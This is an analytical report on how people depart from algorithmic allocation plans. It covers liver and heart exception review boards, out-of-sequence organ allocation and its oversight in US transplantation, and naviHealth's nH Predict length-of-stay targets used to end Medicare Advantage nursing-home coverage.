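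Supervisor approval is a weak answer to this criticism. A supervisor can discount an old jail record, as the worker in the GroupLens post did, but the rule doesn't require it, and the supervisor sees the same one-sided files. The family has no part in the decision. The county's 2024 paper summarises seven discussion groups with 35 participants, including parents, lawyers and social workers, who wanted affected families to have more say in how agencies use such tools. They also worried about surveillance and racism, and some would rather have given the money to families. The county replies that many of their concerns appear unjustified and that the organisers had not shown them the evidence on racial gaps.

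A 2023 analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union, summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 502*, found higher risk scores for households with disabled residents and higher investigation rates for Black families. PMC Intelligence Desk (2026), in *The Number That Knocks*, an advocacy newsletter strongly opposed to these tools, says that a federal disability-discrimination inquiry into the Allegheny tool has been open since 2022 without public findings.

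## Departures from the computed waiting list in US organ transplantation

When a donor's organ becomes available in the United States, software produces a ranked list, called the match run, of the patients who could receive it. An organ procurement organisation, one of the regional bodies that recover organs from donors, offers the organ to the first patient's hospital. If that hospital declines, the offer goes to the next patient's hospital. The match run is therefore an allocation plan for a single organ. Unlike the risk score in Allegheny County, which advises a supervisor, the match run fixes the order of offers.

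The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the ranking rules, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network. There are two main ways to depart from the ranking. A hospital can request an exception to give a patient more priority than the rules do, and clinicians on a review board decide whether to grant it. A procurement organisation can also use its own discretion to skip patients on the list, which is known as allocation out of sequence.

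### How the formulas rank patients

Each organ has its own rules. Liver priority depends mainly on the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which uses laboratory results to estimate a patient's risk of dying within 90 days without a transplant. In 2002 it replaced a score that, according to Dogan and Gurakar (2015) in *Liver Transplantation Update*, relied on subjective signs, such as fluid in the abdomen, and was open to manipulation. Kidney priority depends mostly on waiting time, with adjustments for children, distance and patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys. Adult heart patients are grouped into six statuses, and most patients in the top statuses need objective evidence that the heart is failing to supply the body with enough blood.

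These systems use criteria and weights that stay the same until the network changes its policy, so a hospital can work out in advance roughly where a patient will rank. None of them is a learned model that adapts to new cases.

The rules let a hospital judge whether an organ suits its patient, so declining an offer is not a departure from the plan. This gives hospitals some discretion within the ranking. *Characterization of Transplant Center Decisions to Allocate Kidneys* points out that one hospital's patients sometimes fill the top of a list. That hospital can refuse a kidney for its first patient and accept it for its fifth, and the kidney still counts as allocated in sequence.

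### Liver exceptions, approved in advance

MELD underestimates some patients' need. Liver cancer can kill someone whose liver still works fairly well and whose laboratory results look reassuring. *T2 Hepatocellular Carcinoma Exception Policies That Prolong Waiting Time* (Durkin, Kaplan and Bittermann, 2020) reports that 20–25% of liver recipients get exception points for one stage of the most common liver cancer.

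The hospital submits a form, and the patient's priority does not rise until software or a review board approves the request. Software approves it automatically if the patient meets the written criteria for the diagnosis and the hospital accepts the standard score. Other requests go to one of three specialist boards, which cover adult liver cancer, other adult diagnoses, and children. Under OPTN's rules (2020), five randomly chosen members of the board vote, and a request needs four votes in favour. OPTN's *National Liver Review Board Operational Guidelines* (2020) then allow three appeals: to the same five reviewers, to a separate appeals team, and to the network's liver committee.

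An approved exception score lasts 90 days, after which the hospital must ask for an extension. The board sets these scores relative to the median MELD of recent recipients in the area, for example three points below it. Tying exceptions to the median stops them from automatically outranking everyone else as scores in an area rise.

### One national liver board instead of eleven

Until May 2019, eleven regional boards decided requests for exception points on the liver waiting list. Some boards were more generous than others, and OPTN (2017) proposed a national board to reduce those differences, as well as delays and the reviewers' workload. *Fair is fair* cites a study of nearly 79,000 patients from 2005 to 2012, in which the regions where livers were least scarce had the highest percentages of patients with exception points.

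Foutz (2022), in *National Liver Review Board Two Year Post-Acuity Implementation Report*, compared two years under each arrangement.

| | Regional boards (May 2017 to May 2019) | National board (February 2020 to February 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial requests | 12,491 | 10,083 |
| Initial requests approved automatically | 20.3% | 32.1% |
| Extension requests | 15,389 | 12,686 |
| Extension requests approved automatically | 26.4% | 69.3% |
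| Requests that went to reviewers | 21,280 | 10,649 |

Reviewers had half as many requests to read, mainly because software took over most of the extensions. They also approved a smaller share of initial requests. The approval rate was 87.8% for adults with liver cancer, 64.3% for adults with other diagnoses and 71.5% for children. The median time to a decision fell to 3.73 days.

The national board also changed what happens when reviewers do not respond. Under the old OPTN guidelines, if a regional board had not reached a majority within 21 days, the patient got the requested score unless the physician withdrew the application. The national board denies any request that gets fewer than four votes in favour, so a missing vote now counts against the patient.

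The lower approval rate does not prove that reviewers became stricter, since software may have handled the easiest requests and left them with the doubtful ones. The new rules also took effect at about the same time as distance-based liver sharing and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Fair is fair* reports that liver cancer patients with exceptions did comparatively well under the old boards, which suggests that they had more priority than their risk justified. Encouragingly, patients with and without exceptions have had similar waiting-list outcomes under the national board.

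Clear criteria probably account for much of the improvement, because they let software decide routine cases and give reviewers a standard to compare requests with. In the board's early months, reviewers had no instructions for deciding unusual requests that no policy or guidance covered. OPTN (2020) noted this and proposed a list of factors for them to consider.

### Heart exceptions, reviewed afterwards

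An adult heart patient gets the higher status as soon as the hospital requests it. A regional board reviews the request later, and the patient keeps the status in the meantime, including during an appeal to the board or to the network's heart committee. The board is always from another region, so reviewers are less likely to judge a hospital they compete with for hearts. For example, region 6 reviewed region 1's requests in the year to September 2026, according to OPTN's *Review boards*.

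Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, examined 32,714 requests for 11,508 patients between October 2018 and May 2025. The boards approved 96.9% of the requests. Requests took a median of three days to reach the board, and 3,007 patients (26.1%) received a heart before theirs did. If reviewers took another three days to decide, 4,995 patients (43%) would receive a heart before a decision.

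The boards later denied the requests of 174 of the patients who already had their hearts, too late to help whoever should have received those hearts instead. Of the 86 who had been in status 2, half would otherwise have been in status 4 and another 24 in status 6, the lowest active status. Ahn and colleagues could reconstruct the match run for 163 of the 174, and they estimate that those hearts could have been offered to 11,374 other candidates. That number overstates the harm, because only 163 of those candidates could have received one of the hearts.

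When a hospital transplants a patient whose request is later denied, the heart committee is supposed to scrutinize the hospital, and the network's disciplinary committee may do so too. Ahn and colleagues found no public data on whether anyone investigated the 174 cases. Without that information, other hospitals have little reason to fear the consequences.

One argument for reviewing heart requests afterwards is that a very ill patient might die while waiting for a decision. Ahn and colleagues reply that only 124 patients (1.1%) died or became too ill for a transplant before their requests reached the board. But those patients already had the higher status, and many others avoided the risk by getting a heart quickly. If the 3,007 early recipients had faced the same 1.1% risk while they waited, roughly 32 more patients would have died or become too ill. The true number could be higher if hearts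 went first to the sickest. However, other patients would have received those hearts, and some would have survived as a result.

A third option is a board that answers within hours. This would remove most of the delay, since the three days that requests now spend in transit look like an administrative problem rather than a medical one. Britain's appeals panel for liver patients who fall outside the usual listing criteria has 12 hours to decide a super-urgent case. *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation* reports that the panel approved 52 of 56 super-urgent adult appeals between 2011 and 2020. But it received only 149 appeals of all kinds in those ten years, while the American heart boards receive about 5,000 requests a year.

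### Whether heart patients with exceptions were as ill as their status implied

A hospital that requests an exception claims that its patient's need is about as urgent as that of others in the requested status. Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?*, using data on 17,116 patients. The table gives each group's rate of dying or becoming too ill for a transplant, as a multiple of the rate in status 6.

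| Status | Patients who met the standard criteria | Patients with exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Patients with exceptions in statuses 1 and 2 were at somewhat lower risk than others in the same status, but at much higher risk than patients one status down. Coemans and colleagues conclude that high-priority exceptions are "appropriately placed". In statuses 3 and 4, patients with exceptions were at higher risk than others in the same status, so they may have needed more priority than they got.

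An average can hide many patients who were not very ill. *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution* (Fatma, Patel and colleagues, 2026) scored individual patients on a 50-point scale that predicts death on the waiting list. Among status 1 patients, 33% of those with exceptions scored below 40, compared with 2% of those meeting the standard criteria. Among status 2 patients, the figures were 41% and 19%.

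Part of that gap arises because the score adds points for certain machines that temporarily take over the heart's work, and these machines are also a common way to qualify for status 1. Of the standard status 1 patients, 72% were on one of them, compared with only 5% of those with exceptions. But the score predicted deaths about as well for both groups, so the low scores of patients with exceptions are hard to dismiss entirely. Many exceptions were probably justified and a substantial minority were not.

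Some low-scoring patients may have had a good reason for an exception other than urgency. People with blood type O, very large people and people whose immune systems reject most hearts wait longer for a suitable one. Hospitals requesting exceptions have to describe this disadvantage as medical urgency because the six statuses don't account for it separately. Fatma and colleagues propose giving these patients separate priority points so that reviewers would judge only urgency.

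The boards approve 97% of requests, so they do little of the selecting. How ill the approved patients are depends mainly on which patients hospitals put forward. The share of patients with an exception request ranged from none at some hospitals to all at others. Reviewers do seem to take risk into account somewhat, since patients with a denial had a median risk score of 36 when they joined the list, compared with 39 for the others.

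Written guidance helps reviewers only if they hold hospitals to it. In 2021 a national board took over the review of exception requests for children who need heart transplants, using a guidance document. Harris, Bearl and Wright (2025), in *Utilization of Exception Requests After Implementation of the National Heart Review Board*, read 591 of these requests and found that only 55% followed the guidance. The board approved 97% of those and 85% of the rest. These approval rates can't show whether the guidance missed many deserving cases or reviewers were reluctant to refuse a sick child.

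### The growth of allocation out of sequence

An exception request changes a patient's place in the ranking before an organ is available. In allocation out of sequence, the procurement organisation has an organ and decides not to follow the list. It typically calls a hospital that it expects to accept the organ. That hospital may give it to any of its patients, and hospitals higher on the list may never learn that it was available.

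Departures from the list were rare for a long time. According to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*, about 1 in 45 transplanted organs was allocated out of sequence in 2018, compared with nearly 1 in 5 in 2024. The best detailed figures are for kidneys. In *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) counted every transplanted kidney that was allocated out of sequence between 2020 and 2024.

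| Year | Kidneys transplanted out of sequence | Those whose partner kidney went in sequence | Median rank at which skipping began for kidneys with an in-sequence partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 328 | 97 | 393 |
| 2021 | 789 | 323 | 66 |
| 2022 | 2,089 | 881 | 46 |
| 2023 | 3,489 | 1,315 | 27 |
| 2024 | 4,595 | 1,698 | 28 |

Out-of-sequence transplants made up 22.6% of all kidney transplants from deceased donors in 2024. In 2020, procurement organisations usually offered a kidney to hundreds of patients on the list before departing from it, but by 2024 they often offered it to fewer than 30. Less is known about livers. Henson, Xia and colleagues (2026) began the study *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024* because nobody had described recent practice well.

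Procurement organisations blame the hospitals and the rules. AOPO, their trade association, describes departing from the list as a "rescue pathway" for organs that would otherwise go unused, and says that hospitals have incentives to avoid organs from older or sicker donors. Since 2021, kidneys have also gone first to patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital, which has meant more offers and longer placement times. Yu and colleagues add that federal regulators now judge procurement organisations partly by how many of their organs are transplanted. This gives the organisations a reason to prefer a quick acceptance to a fair search. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* cites a New York Times investigation that attributed part of the increase in departures to favouritism and convenience.

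### Whether skipping patients saved organs

The argument that departing from the list rescues organs depends on what would have happened to them otherwise, which nobody observes. A kidney that went to the 400th patient might have gone to the 35th an hour later, or it might have been discarded. Allegheny County has the same difficulty with families whose reports it dismisses.

Yu and colleagues tried to account for differences between donors by comparing kidneys from the same donor. Of the 8,544 donors with at least one kidney placed out of sequence, about half had another kidney placed in sequence. Patients near the top of the list accepted those in-sequence kidneys, at a median rank of 9. When a patient that high on the list accepted one kidney, the donor's age or medical history is a weak reason for skipping patients to place the other.

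The skipped-ahead kidneys also travelled farther than their partners from the same donors and spent longer without a blood supply, a median of 24.1 hours compared with 19.4. Only 14% went to the hospital that had already accepted the partner kidney. Patients who received the skipped-ahead kidneys did about as well as those who received the partners.

This is good evidence that many of the departures had little to do with the quality of the donor. It does not rule out that some of them saved organs, because the study includes only transplanted kidneys. A kidney can also be damaged or have awkward anatomy when its partner is fine, and the national data do not record this. Anatomy may have played a part, since 58% of the out-of-sequence kidneys were right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and are often harder to implant. A hospital that has accepted one risky kidney may also not want a second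 from the same donor.

In May 2025, the dialysis patients' group DPC (2025) urged HRSA to investigate whether departing from the waiting list reduces the number of discarded organs, and to publish its findings. The investigation would need to cover unused kidneys as well as transplanted ones. One fair test would be to let some procurement organisations depart from the list at an early rank to save a kidney, and others only at a late rank, then compare how many kidneys each group lost.

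### Who benefited

Recipients of the out-of-sequence kidneys were better off in several ways than recipients of the in-sequence partner kidneys. They had spent a median of 2.7 years on dialysis, compared with 4.7 years, and 17% had not started dialysis, compared with 10%. More of them had private insurance (29% compared with 23%) and a college degree (30% compared with 26%). Black patients received 32% of the out-of-sequence kidneys and 40% of the in-sequence ones.

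These differences could arise without anyone intending them. Kidney priority depends heavily on waiting time, so ignoring the list tends to favour people who have waited less. A hospital in a hurry may also call the patient who can arrive soonest and has the fewest complications, and that patient is more likely to be well off. But the ranking is meant to prevent this, and patients who are passed over usually do not find out, so they cannot complain.

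### What the records could show

When procurement organisations skip a patient, they enter a code with the reason, and the network can review the codes afterwards. In its directive of 21 February, HRSA (2025) found "notable deficiencies" in the network's policies, definitions and monitoring, and asked for more detailed data on how often organs went out of sequence and why.

One weakness of the codes is that they record that a patient was skipped but not whether the organ was at risk of going unused. The same code can cover a rescue and a favour to a friendly hospital. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* similarly warns that kidneys leave the sequence for many reasons, so the label does not describe a uniform type of kidney.

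The other weakness is that some departures have no such code. Yu and colleagues had to search free-text notes for words like "aggressive" and "open offer" to find more than a million skipped offers filed under "other". In some open offers, where a hospital may choose any of its patients, the rules require hospitals to enter a refusal for everyone ranked above the recipient. The skipped patients then look as if their hospitals had refused the organ, so researchers cannot find these cases in the national data.

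The reasons hospitals give for refusing kidneys have also become less informative. In 2020, hospitals cited the donor's history for most refusals made before a kidney left the sequence, but by 2024 the most common reason was "other".

### The federal response

In February 2025, HRSA directed the OPTN to submit a plan for fixing the definitions and bringing its members into compliance. The OPTN replied on 31 March (OPTN, 2025), and they then spent weeks discussing what counts as a departure. On 13 May, HRSA asked for a definition that analysts could use to estimate how common departures were, and the OPTN supplied one on 3 June.

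HRSA's *Staying Compliant*, the rules that members received in August 2025, defines allocation out of sequence as any offer, acceptance or transplant that both departs from the match run and breaks the network's policy. It tells procurement organisations to follow the match run and lists five codes that analysts use to find departures. A count based on these codes is practical but does not quite match the definition, because it can include departures that policy allows and misses open offers recorded as refusals. An organisation under pressure to reduce its count could therefore do so by making more open offers.

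In August 2025, the government launched a public online dashboard, which showed that 15.2% of organ allocations in June had been out of sequence. Becker's Hospital Review gives 19% for transplants in 2024. The rate may have fallen, but one month is a short period and the two figures may not count the same thing. According to *HHS reforms organ procurement* (Becker's Hospital Review), the government also opened an anonymous channel for safety complaints and told every procurement organisation to appoint a patient safety officer.

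HRSA's *September 2025 Update* (2025) describes two further steps. The network's disciplinary committee would review the data on departures, and a working group drawn from several committees would propose changes to the rules. A separate Medicare payment programme for kidney transplants monitors how often the patient at the top of a hospital's list gets the organ first offered to them. This monitoring could detect some of the discretion hospitals exercise within the sequence.

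These measures define departures, publicise them and review them afterwards. They give procurement organisations a reason to be careful, but nobody has to approve a departure before the organ goes to someone else.

### Changing the plan for lungs

The government has also tried to reduce departures by changing the ranking. In November 2025, the network's board voted to change the score that ranks lung patients, and the change took effect in 2026. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* says the change should shorten the distances lungs travel, simplify allocation and improve compliance, but "will not completely alleviate" allocation out of sequence.

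If people depart from a plan because it is impractical, making the plan more practical is a better remedy than policing them. The danger is that the new plan follows what procurement organisations already do at the expense of what patients need. Many lung specialists and patients believe this has happened. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) objects that the board appears to have overridden a unanimous recommendation from the network's lung committee, and says the problem had largely resolved itself for lungs. Penn's lung transplant programme said in a July 2026 comment on HRSA's page that it had not seen sufficient evidence for the change.

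The critics have an interest too, since transplant programmes gain or lose patients when the score changes. Assessing their complaint would require comparing figures from before and after May 2026 on unused lungs, lungs allocated out of sequence and deaths on the waiting list. It is too early to do that reliably.

### Is there time to ask first?

The main objection to prior approval is that organs deteriorate. A heart or lung lasts only a few hours outside the body, so a patient could lose the transplant if a reviewer takes an hour. In July 2025, HRSA accepted that transplantation is the system's end goal but said that allocation should still be fair and follow the rules.

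The objection is strongest for hearts and lungs and weaker for kidneys. A kidney that went out of sequence typically spent about 24 hours without a blood supply, and a half-hour decision would add about 2% to that. The 4,595 out-of-sequence kidneys in 2024 come to fewer than 13 a day nationwide, so a small team on call around the clock could handle them. Procurement organisations could keep making ordinary offers while they waited for an answer, so a refusal or a slow reply would not stop the search for a recipient.

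A standard rescue pathway would avoid most individual approvals, because using it would no longer count as a departure from the plan. The network would decide in advance when a procurement organisation may leave the normal order, for instance after a certain number of refusals or hours, and which hospitals it must then call. Yu and colleagues note that a kidney is not usually considered hard to place before rank 100, yet in 2024 skipping began by rank 88 for at least three-quarters of out-of-sequence kidneys. A threshold of rank 100 would have excluded most of these kidneys from the pathway, unless the organisation could show a special reason.

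*Fixing a Mismatch* proposes instead that older or lower-quality kidneys go quickly to older patients nearby. Surgeons could then use these kidneys without waiting for distant hospitals to refuse them. This would suit many of the kidneys at real risk of being wasted. However, fewer than half of the out-of-sequence kidneys between 2020 and 2024 fell in the worst 40% on the quality index the network used, so most departures would need some other justification.

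A rescue pathway could also include open offers, since a hospital is more likely to accept an organ if it can choose which of its patients receives it. To keep these offers fair, the network could require the hospital to offer the organ to its own highest-ranked suitable patient or record why it did not. The network would also need a separate code for open offers so that they no longer look like refusals.

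Recording a reason takes less time than any of the other measures, but free text and a code for "other" have not worked well. A useful entry would give checkable facts: how long the organ had been without a blood supply, how many hospitals had refused it, whether anyone had accepted the donor's other kidney, and why the organisation called this hospital instead of the next one on the list. Most of these facts are already in the network's systems, so software could fill them in. An on-call reviewer would need the same facts, because otherwise the only account of the emergency would come from the organisation that wanted to depart from the list.

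## Holding care managers to a predicted length of stay

Organ procurement organisations can skip patients on a waiting list without asking anyone first. Staff at naviHealth, which manages rehabilitation for American health insurers, were also formally free to keep a patient in care for longer than an algorithm predicted. But the company measured how closely their patients' stays matched the predictions, and former employees say it disciplined staff who missed the target.

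The scarce resource is days of paid care in a nursing home after a hospital stay. The patients had Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, the US public insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, began using naviHealth in July 2019 and bought it in May 2020. Much of what outsiders know about the arrangement comes from a 2023 investigation by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet, which was a Pulitzer Prize finalist. They relied on internal documents, patients' records and interviews with employees, most of them anonymous.

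### What nH Predict estimates

naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million earlier patients. It then estimates how long the patient will stay, how much therapy they will need and what help they will need afterwards. naviHealth has not published how the tool works or any study of its accuracy. The lawsuits call it artificial intelligence, but outsiders can't tell whether it uses machine learning or a simpler way of averaging the stays of similar people.

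The estimate reflects how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that some people leave a nursing home because they can't afford it or their insurance is poor. If an insurer ended many stays too early, later estimates based on those stays could also be too short. An estimate made on arrival also can't account for a fall or an infection in the second week.

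Several former employees nevertheless found the tool useful for understanding what patients were likely to need. Their complaint was about how managers applied it.

### From an estimate to a denial

Dolores Millam broke her leg in the summer of 2020, and her doctor ordered her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. She entered a Wisconsin nursing home on 3 August. Her insurer, UnitedHealthcare, used an algorithm that predicted a stay of 15 days.

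A naviHealth care manager, usually a nurse or therapist, runs the tool for each patient and follows the patient's progress. One training document told care managers to mention the tentative discharge date on their first visit, so that a later denial would not come as a surprise, and to raise it again 24 to 48 hours before the denial.

The estimate also helps set when the care manager reviews whether Medicare still covers the stay. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing with sworn statements from naviHealth managers, says the care manager makes the final choice of date using clinical judgement. STAT reported that naviHealth told care managers to time their reviews so that patients could leave on exactly the predicted day. Even by the company's account, a short estimate can lead to an early review,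 and payment ends through a review.

At the review, the care manager collects the nursing home's records. Medicare covers a stay only if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only in a nursing home. According to UnitedHealth Group, a care manager may approve more days but may not deny them. If the care manager can't establish that the patient qualifies, the case goes to a medical director, a physician who approves or denies further payment.

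A few days after her predicted discharge date, at 4 p.m. on a Friday, Millam learned that payment had ended. She still couldn't put weight on the leg, and staff had to move her with a hoist. She lost an appeal to the insurer and another to an outside contractor that reviews Medicare disputes. She stayed until late October, and her bill reached almost $40,000. In November, a judge ruled that the insurer should pay for all of it.

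Patients who win an appeal may not keep their coverage for long. A former care manager told STAT that after a successful appeal, her supervisor had her request new medical records immediately, and that another denial nearly always followed. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022 and lost a third within days. He went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis. naviHealth says it may issue repeated denials because an obstacle to going home has been removed, such as by installing a ramp, or because it disagrees with the contractor.

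### The 3% and 1% targets

In 2022, naviHealth set care managers a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the predicted length. In 2023, it narrowed the target to less than 1%. STAT found the figures in internal documents, including a presentation of care managers' monthly results against the 1% target.

For a patient with a predicted stay of 17 days, the 2023 target leaves very little room:

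17 days × 1% = 0.17 days, or about four hours

The 2022 target allowed about 12 hours. Neither target allows one more night in the nursing home, so almost any clinical difference between a patient and the average similar patient leads to a departure from the prediction. A nursing-home association testified to the Senate that one patient needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond a predicted stay of 13.2 days.

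The four hours are an average, because naviHealth applied the 1% allowance to the combined predicted days of all of a care manager's patients. One care manager whom STAT interviewed had 27 patients. If the tool predicted 17 days for each, the total would be 459 days and the allowance about four and a half days. A single patient who needed five more days of antibiotics would exceed it, unless others left early.

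The 2023 target also counted short stays, including those of patients who soon go back to hospital. If naviHealth simply added these stays to the total, the measure would reward a bad outcome, because a patient readmitted to hospital on day 5 of a predicted 17 would give the care manager 12 spare days for other patients.

A care manager could also miss the target by chance. Suppose the predictions are right on average, each patient leaves exactly when they should, and individual stays typically differ from the prediction by eight days (the standard deviation). If the differences are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the chance of going over the limit is:

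| Patients | Predicted days in total | Chance of exceeding 3% | Chance of exceeding 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (one caseload) | 459 | 37% | 46% |
| 580 (about a year's patients) | 9,860 | 6% | 30% |

The eight-day figure is an assumption. If it is right, a faultless care manager would rarely miss the original 3% target over a year, but would miss the 1% target almost one year in three.

Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including this one, and for missing paperwork deadlines. Her case doesn't show that missing the length-of-stay target alone was enough to get someone fired. naviHealth told STAT that the 1% figure was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance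 measures. It said that supervisors looked into the reasons for a missed target, and that the company did not apply the target to individual patients.

### How a target works as a gate

naviHealth's written rules put the approval gate on denials, since only a physician could end payment. The rules that UnitedHealth Group describes don't require anyone's approval for a stay that runs past the prediction. The target worked in the opposite direction because it made long stays costly for the care manager who supported them.

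The arrangement had most of the parts of an approval gate for departures from a plan. The predicted days were the baseline plan, the 1% was the tolerance, the monthly figures were the monitoring, and the threat of discipline was the enforcement. But nobody had to judge whether a particular patient should stay longer, so nobody had to give a reason for refusing, and the care manager could decide not to ask for a longer stay.

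Former employees describe less freedom to approve extra days than the company does. Lynch and two other former care managers said most of their requests to extend a stay were denied, if they dared to make them at all. Lynch recalled a 78-year-old man who couldn't yet climb the stairs in his home after knee surgery. She thought Medicare's rules didn't seem to support a longer stay. Her manager had her ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down the stairs on his bottom.

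When departures carry a penalty, the cases that reach a reviewer are no longer a fair sample. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients need to stay past their predicted date, and that extensions need a physician's agreement, as the former employees describe. If care managers request extensions for 36 of the 40 and physicians approve 70% of those requests, about 25 patients get them. If the target discourages care managers and they request only 16, about 11 patients get extensions. The physicians still approve 70% of requests, so an audit of their decisions would find no change.

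The target constrained care managers, who knew the patients best. They spoke with patients and families, whereas physicians worked from the records. The quality of the physicians' review therefore depended on what care managers wrote and whether the physicians read it. In 2021, after one physician repeatedly rejected recommendations for more care, a supervisor told staff that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Some of the patients in the disputed cases that year still needed intravenous antibiotics. naviHealth said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read the whole file.

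UnitedHealth Group has argued in court that care managers' performance measures are irrelevant because care managers can't deny coverage. It has also offered documents to show that physicians' pay doesn't depend on how many requests they approve or deny. Neither point shows that the measures are irrelevant, because a care manager who is allowed to approve more days makes a denial possible by sending the case to a physician instead. The company has about 2,000 care managers and admission reviewers and 122 physicians, so it needs most cases to be resolved before they reach a physician.

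There is a reasonable case for some pressure to shorten stays. Nursing homes have long made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, and most people would rather recover at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. A care manager who approved every extension would waste money and could harm patients. A paper by UnitedHealth staff reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care. But cutting necessary days also saves money, so the savings can't show that the target was well set.

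naviHealth did have a formal gate on some requests to begin rehabilitation. Its front-line reviewers couldn't approve rehabilitation for most people who already lived in nursing homes, or for some people with dementia or wounds. They had to send these requests to a physician, and a current and a former employee told STAT that physicians usually denied them. naviHealth disputed this but said it didn't know its own denial rates. In November 2023, it let front-line reviewers approve more of these cases themselves, after what it called an internal review.

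### What is documented and what is disputed

The company denies only that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Even if that is true, the tool could still influence when a review takes place and how hard a care manager argues for more time.

| Subject | Documented | Reported by staff or alleged in court | Company's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Internal documents set 3% for 2022 and less than 1% for 2023 | Staff risked discipline even if patients needed the days | One of several measures, never used in isolation |
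| Timing of reviews | The tool helps to set review dates | Staff had to aim for the predicted date | Care managers choose dates by clinical judgement |
| Denials | A physician cited the estimate in a 2019 case | The tool replaces doctors' judgement | Physicians alone deny care, using Medicare's criteria |
| Requests for admission | Staff ran the tool when referring cases to physicians, until May 2023 | The tool was used to screen requests | Physicians never relied on it to deny admission |

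The 2019 case is the best public evidence that a physician took one of the tool's estimates into account. The tool predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Two days before payment ended, a naviHealth physician cited that figure in asserting that she no longer qualified. She couldn't dress herself or use the toilet alone, and a judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". But UnitedHealth Group was not her insurer and did not yet own naviHealth. One case also can't show how often physicians relied on the tool.

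### What the 90% and 0.2% figures measure

The best-known figures about nH Predict come from the *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against UnitedHealth Group, which alleges that the tool has a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The error rate is the share of appealed denials that the company or a judge allegedly reversed. The plaintiffs state it "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but haven't yet proved it.

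Even if 90% of appeals succeed, the error rate for all denials could be almost anything. Suppose patients appeal 0.2% of 10,000 denials. That makes 20 appeals, of which 18 succeed. Nobody has reviewed the other 9,980 denials. The error rate would be 0.18% if all of those were correct and 99.98% if all were wrong.

Patients who appeal are probably not typical. People with a strong case or a determined relative have more reason to try, which would make the success rate on appeal higher than the overall error rate. But some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal. A reversal doesn't always prove that the original decision was wrong, since the second reviewer may have newer records. A denial upheld on appeal may also be wrong, as Millam's two failed appeals show. Appeals review the decision to stop paying, so their outcomes can't show whether the predicted length of stay was accurate.

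The complaint's 0.2% figure is weaker still. It comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mainly serve people too young for Medicare. It also can't be right for the denials at issue here. STAT reports that Medicare Advantage patients filed more than 227,000 fast-track appeals in 2022 against decisions to end rehabilitation services. If only 0.2% of such decisions were appealed, there would have been over 113 million decisions in a programme with about 31 million members.

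Better figures exist for requests for approval in advance. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of insurers, reports that Medicare Advantage patients appealed about 12% of denials in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. Insurers therefore had at least about 10% of all their denials overturned, which is a serious rate. But the figure covers every kind of care and every insurer, and it can't be used to judge whether the 88% of denials that nobody appealed were correct.

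A review of a random sample of denials by independent clinicians would give a much better estimate of how many were justified. UnitedHealth Group says it offered the plaintiffs the records of a random sample of patients and never got a reply. It made the offer to help identify the staff involved, but clinicians could use the same records for this review.

### The Senate report of October 2024

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began looking into Medicare Advantage denials in 2023, and its majority staff published *Refusal of Recovery* in October 2024. The *Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota in the lawsuit cites that report's finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

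This is much stronger evidence of a change in practice than the figures in the complaint, because it doesn't depend on who appealed. It can't show how much of the increase came from the algorithm, because UnitedHealthcare handed the management of this care to naviHealth when it began using the tool, and new staff and new admission rules could also have raised the rate. The investigation focused particularly on approval in advance, so the increase may be better evidence of who got into a nursing home than of how long they could stay.

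The report also covered other software, including a model that approves requests automatically and a proposed tool to flag denials that patients were likely to appeal. An insurer could use such a flag to recheck doubtful denials, or to approve care for patients likely to appeal while still denying it to others.

### Rules on who decides

Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to decide whether care is medically necessary based on the individual patient's circumstances. They may not rely on an algorithm that ignores those circumstances. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, told STAT that insurers may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end care because of the prediction alone. A clinician must reassess the patient first. A judge had already applied this principle in *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), ruling that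 Medicare patients in nursing homes had a right to an individual assessment of their need for physical therapy.

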